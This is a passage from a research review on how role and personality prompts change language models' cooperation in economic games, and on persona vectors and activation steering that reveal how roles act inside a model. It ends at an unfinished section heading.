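Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, conveyed the conduct through characters instead, writing three short descriptions for each of four attitudes. One selfish character was "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success", one competitive character was a ruthless equities trader, and one altruistic character was a selfless philanthropist. The controls were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and no role.

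Three versions of GPT-3.5 played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. They also played the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. To avoid depending on one layout, Phelps and Russell combined each description with 30 random variations in details such as capital letters, the names of the options and their order. This produced 29,146 valid games of the prisoner's dilemma and 7,865 of the dictator game, with these average levels of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1:

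| Role | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

All four attitudes moved the model in the expected direction in both games. The competitive players cooperated less than the selfish players, whom Phelps and Russell had expected to cooperate least. The cooperative role added only 6 points in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because GPT-3.5 already played similarly without it.

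The roles affected strategy as well as the overall cooperation rate, because they changed how players responded to their partners. The cooperative players cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with one that opened by defecting. In two of the three versions of GPT-3.5, the competitive players showed no significant response to the partner's behaviour. In the latest version, the altruistic players cooperated at least 75% of the time, even with a partner that always defected.

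The effects were large compared with sampling error, but not with the effects of small changes to the prompt. Setups with the same attitude differed in layout, in which of the three descriptions they used and in whether the prompt asked the language model to explain each choice. In Phelps and Russell's statistical model, a typical difference between these setups (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7, while the competitive role divided the odds by about 2.3 in the reference case. A user who tried one competitive prompt in one layout could therefore easily have seen no effect, or twice the usual effect.

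The game instructions also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role. Most people who write "You are a ruthless negotiator" don't add that instruction, so the role alone might have less effect.

### Personality types and trait scores

A personality type describes a person but doesn't specify how to play a particular game. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) assigned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each of the 16 types from Myers-Briggs, a popular personality test that classifies people on four dimensions, such as thinking or feeling. Each prompt contained the type's name and five traits. Every pair of types, including pairs of the same type, played ten 20-round games, for a total of 1,360 games.

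| Dimension | Cooperation by each side |
|---|---|
| Extraverted / introverted | 46% / 52% |
| Sensing / intuitive | 50% / 49% |
| Thinking / feeling | 22% / 76% |
| Judging / perceiving | 49% / 49% |

Without a personality, the model cooperated 7% of the time. The feeling types raised cooperation by 69 points, a much larger change than any in Phelps and Russell's study. The thinking types cooperated less than the feeling types but more than the baseline, so comparing only the two groups would suggest that a thinking personality makes the model less cooperative. Part of the thinking types' increase may be a response to more cooperative opponents, since half of the types they played against were feeling types, while the players without a personality faced one another.

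The descriptions of three of the eight feeling types include the phrase "value harmony and cooperation", and none of the thinking types' descriptions do. But when Qiu gave the model only the type's label, such as "You are an ESTP (Entrepreneur)", the difference between feeling and thinking types became slightly larger, and many pairs of intuitive feeling types cooperated in every round. The model evidently associates the labels with stereotypes that affect its play at least as strongly as the written traits do. It also applied these stereotypes to its opponents. When it played without an assigned personality, it tended to cooperate with feeling types and defect against thinking types.

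In another version, Qiu removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt. Average cooperation stayed at 49%, and the feeling types still cooperated more than the thinking types. The roles therefore seem to set a general tendency to cooperate that doesn't depend on reciprocity, though strategies can change without changing the average.

The gap between thinking and feeling types also appeared in two other small models. With Gemma 3 4B, the feeling types cooperated 58% of the time and the thinking types 2%. With a Qwen2.5 model of about a billion parameters, the gap was smaller but still significant. The roles affected scores less predictably than cooperation. With Llama, the thinking types averaged 45.5 points per game and the feeling types 41.2. With Gemma, the feeling types averaged more (35.5 points to 31.5), probably because pairs of feeling types cooperated so steadily. The feeling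 types also earned more when Llama played the stag hunt.

The roles of a few players can also affect everyone else. Qiu arranged 50 players in a network where a few had many connections, and gave the five best-connected players the same type. Cooperation across the network was 67.5% when those five were ESFJs, a feeling type, and 28% when they were ENTJs, a thinking type. In two other random networks, the figures were 70% versus 37% and 55% versus 28%. The five players took part in many of the interactions, so their own choices account for some of the difference.

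In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave models numerical personality scores instead of descriptions. They first had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fill in a standard questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). All three scored between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 on agreeableness, compared with an average of 3.7 for people. Each model then played 100 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed-rule programs. It played the full set twice, once without any personality information and once with its own five scores in the prompt.

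The personality scores either increased cooperation or left it about the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or chose at random, and earned less as a result. Cooperating with a player who always defects only loses points, so the personality information led to worse play in that match.

These scores were supposed to describe what the model was already like, so it is odd that they had any effect. Either a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it plays, or seeing a high agreeableness score in the prompt works as a hint to cooperate, or both. Either way, a researcher cannot use the questionnaire to check whether a role has changed the model's strategy.

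Sakai and colleagues then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect. The researchers describe the result as "a behavioral bias rather than a deterministic control mechanism". GPT-5 cooperated more selectively than the older models. Even without personality information, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the study doesn't show how trait scores affect a model that works through the game before choosing.

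### Short biographies

A prompt that gives a character's biography can leave the model to infer the character's personality and behavior. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies of Portuguese characters. One is Pedro Silva, 28, who sells cars in Lisbon and lives on commission. Another is Carla Martins, 40, a nurse with two children who prefers a safe outcome to a gamble.

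In each round, the character and a partner talked and then secretly chose to split or steal, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which was given no biography. Four open models each played all 20 characters at two levels of randomness, for a total of 160 games of 15 rounds each.

Both players split in about 74% of the rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B split in every round of most games, regardless of the character they played. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B varied their play more. Of the five character groups, the trusting and the dutiful cooperated most consistently.

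The "analytical" group stole most often from a partner who split, but it contains only two characters, a detached rationalist and a man who loves risk. Each combination of character, model and randomness setting occurred once, so this group's results come from just 16 games. Leon and colleagues also ran no games without a biography, so they can compare characters with one another but cannot show how a biography changes the model's usual play.

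The partner also complicates the comparison because it had no fixed rule, so different characters could face different behaviour. Ministral's characters often revealed their decision during the conversation, before the partner had chosen. A friendly partner can also hide differences between characters. Hugo Campos, for example, retaliates when betrayed, but against a partner that never steals he has no reason to act differently from the most forgiving character.

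Hugo's biography also shows that these texts contain more than biographical facts. Another character, Tiago Oliveira, does whatever benefits him most and feels no remorse, which is close to an instruction to steal. This makes the steady cooperation of Phi-4 and Ministral more striking, because describing a character as selfish often failed to make them act selfishly.

### A war game played through fixed weights

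Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested one-line biographies in PERIL, a game similar to the board game Risk. Players place armies on a map, attack neighbouring regions and try to conquer the world. The models did not choose the moves themselves. Before play began, each model set numerical weights for a list of rules, such as attacking when its units outnumber the defender's or placing units next to enemy regions. A program then gave every allowed move points according to these weights and picked one at random:

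P(move) = points for the move / total points for all allowed moves

If one attack has 50 points and nine others have 5 each, the program picks the first with probability 50/95, or about 53%. The weights are therefore a strategy in the game-theoretic sense, but they can't change during a game, so a player never adapts to an opponent.

Licato and colleagues drew 175,000 personas from a large collection of machine-written descriptions. GPT-4o mini rated each one on features including strategic thinking, military expertise and willingness to take risks. A program then selected 50 personas whose ratings varied as much as possible. In each run, the 50 players met in random pairs for 49 rounds of 25 games, or 1,225 games. Each player received a skill rating based on its results.

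The researchers compared two ways of turning a persona into weights. In the direct method, the model read the rules and set each weight between 0 and 100, with 5 as the default. In the questionnaire method, the model played the persona and responded to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" without seeing the rules. The researchers had decided in advance which rules each answer would favour. Agreeing with this statement added points to rules such as targeting the player with the fewest regions and subtracted points from their opposites.

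Let r be a rule's points as a share of the maximum, from −1 to 1. The published formula then simplifies to:

weight = 5 + 47.5r if r is positive

weight = 5 + 0.1r if r is zero or negative

On the questionnaire, a persona's strongest possible agreement raises a rule's weight from 5 to 52.5, while its strongest disagreement lowers the weight only to 4.9.

The table gives the correlation between a persona's rating for strategic thinking and its success in the game, with two results for each method. Licato and colleagues tested every model except GPT-4o in two series.

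| Model | Questionnaire | Direct weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Mistral Small, first series | 0.24, 0.38 | 0.00, 0.06 |
| Mistral Small, second series | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, first series | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.02, 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, second series | 0.21, 0.39 | 0.04, −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, first series | 0.57, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, second series | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.09 |

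With 50 personas, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant. GPT-4o's results fit the researchers' conclusion well. Strategic personas won more often with the questionnaire, but not when the model set the weights directly. In one questionnaire run, a geopolitical strategist came first, a retired CIA officer fourth, a person afraid of throwing things away fifth, and a young child laughing at a street performer last.

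Llama 4 is a partial exception. One of its direct results for strategic thinking was significant (0.35), while one of its questionnaire results was not (0.25). The direct method also produced significant correlations with military expertise (0.38 and 0.30) and with the persona's rated aptitude for PERIL (0.38). So at least one model could sometimes turn a persona into suitable weights without the questionnaire. Llama 3 8B's results, by contrast, were mostly weak even with the questionnaire.

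GPT-4o's results also repeated better with the direct method than with the questionnaire. The players' rankings correlated at 0.52 between the two direct runs, but at only 0.28, just short of significance, between the two questionnaire runs. Licato and colleagues found this counterintuitive because they had designed the questionnaire to make play more consistent.

The figures are less contradictory than they seem. If only strategic thinking carried over between the questionnaire runs, the rankings from those runs would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.40, or 0.20. The observed correlation was not much higher, at 0.28, so most of what repeated may have been related to strategic thinking. The direct players must have differed in other ways that lasted from one run to the next. These differences could be effects of the personas that the ratings missed. They could also be due to chance, since a model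 that sets dozens of weights will happen to give some players a better set, and any player that kept its weights would keep the advantage. Asking for weights several times with the same persona would distinguish the two explanations.

It is unclear how much of the questionnaire's success came from the role and how much from the researchers. The model supplied the answers, so it must have associated the strategist with different preferences than the child. But GPT-4 drafted the questions, the researchers edited them, and the mapping from answers to rules was fixed in advance. The mapping determined what each preference meant for play, a step the direct method left to the model. It also guaranteed some of the consistency that the study credits to the questionnaire, because a single answer raises one rule and lowers its opposite.

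A stricter test would keep the questionnaire answers but assign them to rules at random. If strategic personas then lost their advantage, that would show the advantage depends on how answers are mapped to rules. The reported correlations compare personas only with one another, so they don't show whether a strategist plays better than the model would without a role. Adding a player whose weights came from the same questionnaire, answered without a persona, could test this.

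All the games had two players, but many of the rules make a visible difference only with three or more, so the direct method may have changed weights that could not affect the result. Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that a model told to be a strategist will choose a strategist's rules. Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act like a persona may not be enough to produce realistic and varied decisions.

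### Acting as a human participant

Roles had little effect in a task where the model also chose its own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players learn to brew six potions. On each turn, a player picks a potion and then guesses its ingredients in order. Recipes need two or four ingredients, and knowing one recipe can help with another. After a practice phase, players have 144 turns to pursue any potions they like.

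Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model. People tended to explore gradually and then rehearse the recipes in turn, while several models settled on one recipe and repeated it. The researchers then told Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to act as the human participants, describing the conditions of the original experiment and explaining that the participants were university students.

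The student role did little to make either model's choices more human, and one of the few clear changes made Gemini's choices less so. Without the role, Gemini repeated its previous goal about as often as people did, but with the role it did so less often. It also rotated through the potions more often and more consistently. Telling Gemini to reason step by step had much the same effect, so the change may not have depended on imitating a student.

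The role "a university student in an experiment" implies very little about which potion to brew. A model could adopt the role and still make the same choices, so the study can't distinguish adopting the role from ignoring it.

### The language of the game

The same role may also have different effects in different languages. Leon and colleagues ran their game in European Portuguese and warn that the results may not carry over to English. They cite a 2025 study by Proverbio and colleagues that tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in five languages. According to Leon and colleagues, the models cooperated more when the game was in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. Assigning the models cooperative or selfish personalities also changed how often they defected, but not always as game theory would predict.

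Results may differ between languages because translation changed the prompt's meaning, not because of the language itself. Translated prompts can describe the payoffs differently, as the Arabic and Chinese ones did in Han and colleagues' study, and even a careful translation may replace a neutral word for "defect" with one that suggests betrayal.

A study that tests roles in several languages needs a no-role baseline in each language. If a model cooperates in 70% of English games and 50% of Mandarin games without a role, and in 50% of both with a selfish role, then the role lowered cooperation by 20 points in English and did not change it in Mandarin. Comparing the English baseline with the Mandarin results under the role would attribute the effect of the translation to the role.

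### Whether naming the conduct makes the effect larger

More explicit prompts did not consistently have larger effects in these studies. Malicious instructions strongly affected who won, and the vaguest role, a university student, had almost no effect. But the largest measured change in cooperation came from personality types, which fall between the two in explicitness. Feeling types raised cooperation by 69 points in Qiu's study, while competitive descriptions lowered it by 22 points in Phelps and Russell's.

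Much of that contrast could come from the models and how often they cooperated without a role. Qiu's model did so in only 7% of its choices, which left a lot of room for an increase, while GPT-3.5 started at 56%. Phi-4 cooperated so consistently that the biographies had little visible effect on it. The studies also used different games and opponents, so we can learn little about the wording by ranking their effects by size.

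Comparisons within a study are more informative, and some contradict the rule. In Qiu's experiments, a label alone produced slightly more extreme play than a label with a list of traits. Han and colleagues' line "You are cooperative" named the conduct about as plainly as possible, but it backfired with two of the five models.

A role's relevance to the choice seems to matter more than how explicitly the role names the conduct. Sakai and colleagues presented five traits in the same numerical format and found a strong effect for agreeableness, the trait most closely related to cooperation, but little effect for the others. Similarly, among Qiu's four dimensions, thinking versus feeling made a difference of 55 points, while judging versus perceiving made none. The model has to connect the role to the decision, and PERIL suggests that this step can fail when the decision is complicated. The connection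 is much easier to make in a two-option game than in a war game with dozens of rules or in a real negotiation.

A change in what a model says about its motives does not by itself show that it has made this connection. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that even strong steering, which alters a model's activations directly, can produce forgiving language without much change in behaviour.

A clean test would vary how explicitly the prompt states one disposition and keep everything else the same. For example, one model could play the same fixed opponents with "Do not value cooperation", "You are a selfish person", "You sell cars on commission", and no added text. Each prompt would need several wordings, given how much prompt details mattered in Phelps and Russell's study. None of the studies here made that comparison.

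## How a role acts inside the model

Researchers can tell from a model's choices whether a role changed its decision, but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read and alter the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Doing so can show whether the role affects the decision itself or only the accompanying text.

### Persona vectors

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A role in the prompt can change these numbers. A particular combination of increases and decreases across the whole list, called a direction, often has a clear meaning, although a single number rarely does.

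Runjin Chen and colleagues set out a way to find directions for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers write instructions that bring out a trait and others that suppress it, then have the model answer the same questions under both. They average the activations of each group at one layer and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Whatever the two groups share, such as the topic, largely cancels out. The remainder is the persona vector. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector each time the model produces a token:

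new activations = activations + β × v

A positive β pushes the model towards the trait and a negative β pushes it away, while the prompt stays the same.

In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. If activations average (3, 1) over altruistic answers and (1, 2) over selfish ones, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). Researchers measure how far an answer lies along the vector, called its projection, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. An answer at (2, 2) has a projection of 2 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 2. Adding half the vector moves the answer to (3, 1.5) and raises its projection to 4.5.

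The 2025 paper studied traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. It reported that prompts encouraging a trait shifted the model's activations along the trait's vector before the model began to answer, and that larger shifts went with stronger displays of the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) turns this into a tool for people who write system prompts. It projects the activations at the prompt's last token onto each trait's vector and presents the result as a forecast of the chatbot's character. Scores for different traits have very different scales, so a higher score for humour than for empathy does not mean the chatbot will be more humorous than empathetic.

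Persona vectors come from prompted answers, so similar prompts are partly guaranteed to move a model along them. It is more informative to test whether a vector made from one kind of task works on another, and whether adding it changes what the model does.

A steering vector reproduces some roles much less well than a prompt does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 that Llama 3.1 8B reached with a prompt. For imitating public figures, however, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. The researchers suggest that a vector cannot supply knowledge not already active in the context, whereas a name in a prompt lets the model draw on what it learned about that person.

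### How far a role moves the Assistant

Later work used the same method to map whole characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three models 275 roles, from lawyer and tutor to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered 240 questions under each, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the activations separately for answers that stayed in role and answers given without a role, then looked for the direction along which the characters differed most.

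That direction was nearly the same in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default Assistant was within 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average activations across the roles.

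Professional roles are therefore close to the model's usual character. Lu and colleagues found that models given roles such as lawyer or researcher typically took on the role while still identifying as an AI. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Marks and colleagues left open whether a role replaces the Assistant or the Assistant plays the role. For professional roles, these results favour the view that the Assistant plays the role.

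An expert role could affect the model even if it moves the activations only a short way along this axis. The axis measures how much the speaker resembles the Assistant, and an economist's way of working could be represented along another direction. Together, all the directions that separated the characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers.

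The model's position along the axis also depends heavily on what the user has just asked. In one conversation, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the Assistant. They moved back after the user asked for a series of practical explanations, and Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A role can fade when the user turns to bounded technical tasks, and people often assign expert roles for such tasks.

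In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study what a role adds. This second network breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Gemma 3 4B replied to emotional messages as itself and in four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and also wrote stories with characters of its own.

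The four roles kept a core set of features associated with the Assistant that the story characters lacked. The roles differed from the Assistant mainly in the middle and later layers. Features for tone increased most at layer 17, and features for concepts such as "dog" or "teacher" increased most at layer 22. Both increases were largest in the role-play answers. Tone and subject matter are part of a character's voice. The experiment had little chance of revealing a difference in problem-solving method, because the answers were only 50 tokens long and responded to everyday remarks.

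Models may already show by default much of what people want from an expert role. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models already strongly expressed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including being resourceful, goal-oriented and curious. The strongest steering raised those scores by an average of 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general traits such as sarcasm. Scores near the top of a scale cannot rise much, and gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so these figures are better evidence of the models' defaults than of whether better planning is possible.

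### Altruism in six games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Johnathan Sun and Andrew Zhang applied persona vectors to strategic choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then subtracted the average activations for the self-interested answers from those for the altruistic answers at layer 20 of 28 to get an altruism vector.

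They then had the model play six games, none of which had appeared in the dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game with $100 to divide. The other four were:

- **Ultimatum game:** the model proposes how to split $100, and the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing.
- **Trust game:** any money the model sends triples, and the other player decides how much to return.
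- **Overfishing:** both players take fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take too many.
- **Apology game:** the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back.

The model played each game 50 times under each of ten instructions and 50 times without one. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the altruism ratings and the projection onto the vector. Instructions to be self-interested produced much the same results as no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default in these games, or that its direction for selfishness may not be the opposite of its direction for altruism.

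These prompts told the model how to behave instead of assigning it a role. One begins "Your responses should emphasize helping and benefiting others". The experiment therefore shows how explicit instructions affect a model internally, and a role could have a weaker effect.

Adding the vector changed the model's choices even though the prompt contained no altruistic wording. Average giving in the dictator game rose from $15 to as much as $55, at β = 3. The model's stated reasons also changed. Its use of "kind" rose from 0.02 times per answer without steering to 1.1 with it. At β = −3, it used "utility" 1.5 times per answer, up from 0.2 without steering.

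Pushing the model away from altruism had a weaker and less regular effect. Choices became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but beyond that the model offered more money again in the dictator and ultimatum games. This pattern fits the idea that selfishness has its own direction. It could also be a sign that the steering damaged the model, because at extreme settings the reasons it gave stopped matching its choices and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

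### From a single word to a choice

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test of role prompts. Llama 3.1 8B played the dictator game without a role and with two role prompts that differed by one word, "a generous decision maker" and "a selfish decision maker".

| Role | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
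| Generous | 49.1% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

Here the selfish prompt had a large effect and the generous one had hardly any, the reverse of what Sun and Zhang found. The models' default behavior probably explains the difference. Llama already gave away nearly half, so a generous role had little to add, while Qwen gave only $15 and had little room to become more selfish.

The researchers calculated the shares from the model's next-token probabilities, before it wrote any explanation. The difference is therefore in the decision and can't come from the style of the answer.

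To find out what caused the difference in giving between the generous and selfish roles, the researchers identified 2,048 internal features that consistently distinguished the two roles across nine pairs of prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing a group of 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing a random group of the same size lowered it by 0.6 points. The reverse replacement raised giving under the selfish prompt.

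A steering vector built from these features also worked in games that were not used to build it. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Its answers to three trick arithmetic questions barely changed, so the vector was not simply raising or lowering every number. The one-word role therefore changed something the model uses in several decisions about sharing.

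Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, add a comparison that was missing from the studies of role prompts in games. Llama 3 8B chose between two ways to split money between itself and a stranger. One prompt named a persona, and another also described how that persona decides. The researchers also steered the model without mentioning the trait. In the table, higher numbers mean that the choices fit the trait better:

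| Trait | No role | Role named | Role and decision rule | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Dislikes unequal splits | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Self-interested | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Maximises the total | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Naming the role alone changed the model's choices for three of the four traits. It had no effect on self-interest, which the model already showed without a role. Adding the decision rule strengthened all four traits, so in this game the model inferred part of the rule from the role and followed it more closely when the prompt stated it.

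### When words and choices diverge

Sun and Zhang's judge rated the model's whole response, including its explanation, while the amount of money measured only what the model did. The ratings and the amounts did not always change in proportion. In the apology game, altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the amount the model offered rose by only half.

Ratings and choices diverged more sharply with a vector for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang made it in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved someone who had behaved badly before. Ratings for forgiveness rose in all eight as β increased. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, in a game where it could pay to punish a player who had taken too much, and when it chose between partners with good and bad records.

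The explanations from the trust game suggest why. Without steering, they tended to express sympathy for the other player and focus on the possible gains from investing. With strong steering, they described rebuilding confidence step by step, and the model sent a cautious sum of about $30. The judge rated this language as highly forgiving. A person might also consider a small first payment a sensible way to forgive, so part of the gap depends on using the amount sent to measure forgiveness. Even so, anyone reading only the explanations would have concluded that steering made the model more generous to people who had wronged it.

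The study tested only one small model. GPT-4.1 mini filtered the answers used to build the vectors and also rated the results, so its biases could have affected both steps. The tested model made one decision per game. Some prompts described earlier rounds, but the model's choice never affected a later one, so the results don't show what strategy it would use in repeated play.

A similar gap appears with larger models and ordinary role prompts. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters in 40 unfinished stories. At each important decision, the researchers removed the character's personality and goals from the prompt, kept the name, location and memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model rated every action on a five-step scale from giving way to using force, threats or deceit.

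In about three-quarters of decisions, the model's choice without the personality was already one that the character would accept. Adding the personality led to a different action that suited the character in only 7% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 18% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of decisions. Interviews during the story showed that the models knew their characters well, but the personality did not change more choices for characters with higher interview scores. The character Isolde Varne put her own supremacy above any moral limit in every interview, but she backed down at a point that called for force, as did the model without her personality.

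These percentages probably understate a role's effect. The model that chose again could still infer the character's personality from earlier scenes, where the character had acted in role. The scale also measures only how hard a character pushes, so two very different plans can get the same score.

### What training changes

The effect of a role depends on how developers trained the model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was one model before and after a stage of further training. The researchers changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and recorded how much this shifted the model's odds of choosing answer A over answer B.

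After training, the average shift was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before. In OLMo-3, training on example answers changed the effects unevenly. It strengthened them in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and type of question, but weakened the effect of the persona's gender on every type. Later training on people's preferences between answers came closer to raising or lowering all the effects together. Patterns learned from one model predicted another model's effects poorly. Hu and colleagues, who built PRISM, proposed that roles strengthen what a model learned in instruction tuning and weaken its recall of facts. Zhou and colleagues' results support the general idea that roles act through later training, but they asked about opinions and decisions and did not test recall.

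Developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. Oh and colleagues derived what this should do to roles when the training prompts include them. If a model solves a problem with probability μ in a given role before training, its accuracy afterwards is

accuracy = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k is larger the further training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose k is 9, and the model succeeds 30% of the time as a carpenter and 60% of the time as a mathematician. After training, the figures are 79% and 93%. The weaker role gains more, so the choice of role matters less.

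Oh and colleagues measured stability by dividing a model's accuracy in its worst role by its accuracy in its best. A score of 1 means the role makes no difference to accuracy. They used 16 roles, including a math expert, a kindergartener, a carpenter and someone "dumb". On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-32B scored 0.97, Llama 3.3 70B 0.93 and Gemma 3 27B 0.92. Of the three, only Qwen3-32B had training centred on checked answers, but the models also differ in many other ways. The smaller Qwen3-8B, which had learned by imitating larger models instead, scored 0.96.

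The controlled comparison started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on school mathematics in several ways. In the version that Oh and colleagues call PerMix-RLVR, every training problem came with a randomly chosen role, none of which appeared in the test. The results on MATH500 were as follows:

| Further training | Worst role | Best role | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.62 |
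| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.81 |
| Checked answers, no roles | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.68 |
| Checked answers, varied roles (PerMix-RLVR) | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.82 |

Training on checked answers alone changed stability only slightly. On easy programming problems, it lowered the stability score from 0.74 to 0.72. Training the model to imitate worked solutions raised stability much more but made the model less accurate. The claim that checked rewards alone make models insensitive to roles is therefore weaker than the comparison of model families suggests. Including varied roles in the training had a clearer effect because it improved performance in the bad roles. The best role did slightly worse than after training without roles.

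For reasoning models, this suggests that a role should seldom change whether the answer to a checkable problem is right. That fits the result that small models solved calculus problems even when told to play kindergarteners. The experiment used a small conventional model and solutions of at most 512 tokens during training, so it can't show how large an effect much longer training of this kind would have.

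The same formula allows a role more influence over strategy. If a geometric and an algebraic approach succeed equally often, training strengthens both by the same factor, so a role that favours geometry keeps its influence. The formula doesn't apply to negotiation, which has no answer that a program can check.

Direct evidence on how personas affect long reasoning is scarce. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) made persona vectors for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from prompts such as "Respond like a strategic planner." In one example, adding the "arbiter" vector partway through the model's reasoning made it commit to a solution and stop reasoning. Deciding when to stop is part of a method, but this is only one example.

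### Inferring a writer and adopting a method

The argument for role prompts depends on the assumption that a model given a role infers a writer of that kind. Evidence from the model's activations supports a weaker version of this assumption. Different roles produce measurably different activations, and similar characters produce similar ones. But the Assistant persona remains present in professional roles, so "You are an economist" seems to produce an Assistant with an economist's features rather than an economist. That may be enough for the argument to hold, since an assistant that adopts an expert's habits could still solve problems differently.

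There is good evidence that, for simple choices, the model reproduces the writer's method as well as the voice. In Llama 3.1 8B, one word in the prompt changed how much money the model gave away, even though it had not yet written any explanation. Researchers could trace part of this change to particular features inside the model and reproduce it in other games. This shows that a role can affect a model's choices as well as its style.

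The idea that a role steers a model toward a particular strategy remains largely untested for methods with many steps, such as a proof or a negotiation plan. Telling a model to be selfish nearly tells it what to choose in a dictator game, but telling it to be a mathematician doesn't tell it which line of proof to follow. Nobody in these studies took the change that an expert role makes in a model's activations, added it to the same model without the role, and checked whether the model then chose a different approach to the same problem.

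## Why the study of prompting lags behind its use

People already use prompts to direct work that lasts for hours or days, but most experiments on prompting still use short questions and simple games. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the prompts behind a research result, one in mathematics and one in cryptography. These are rare public examples of prompts used to steer long tasks, but neither company reported a comparison run with a different prompt.

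### A proof by 64 agents

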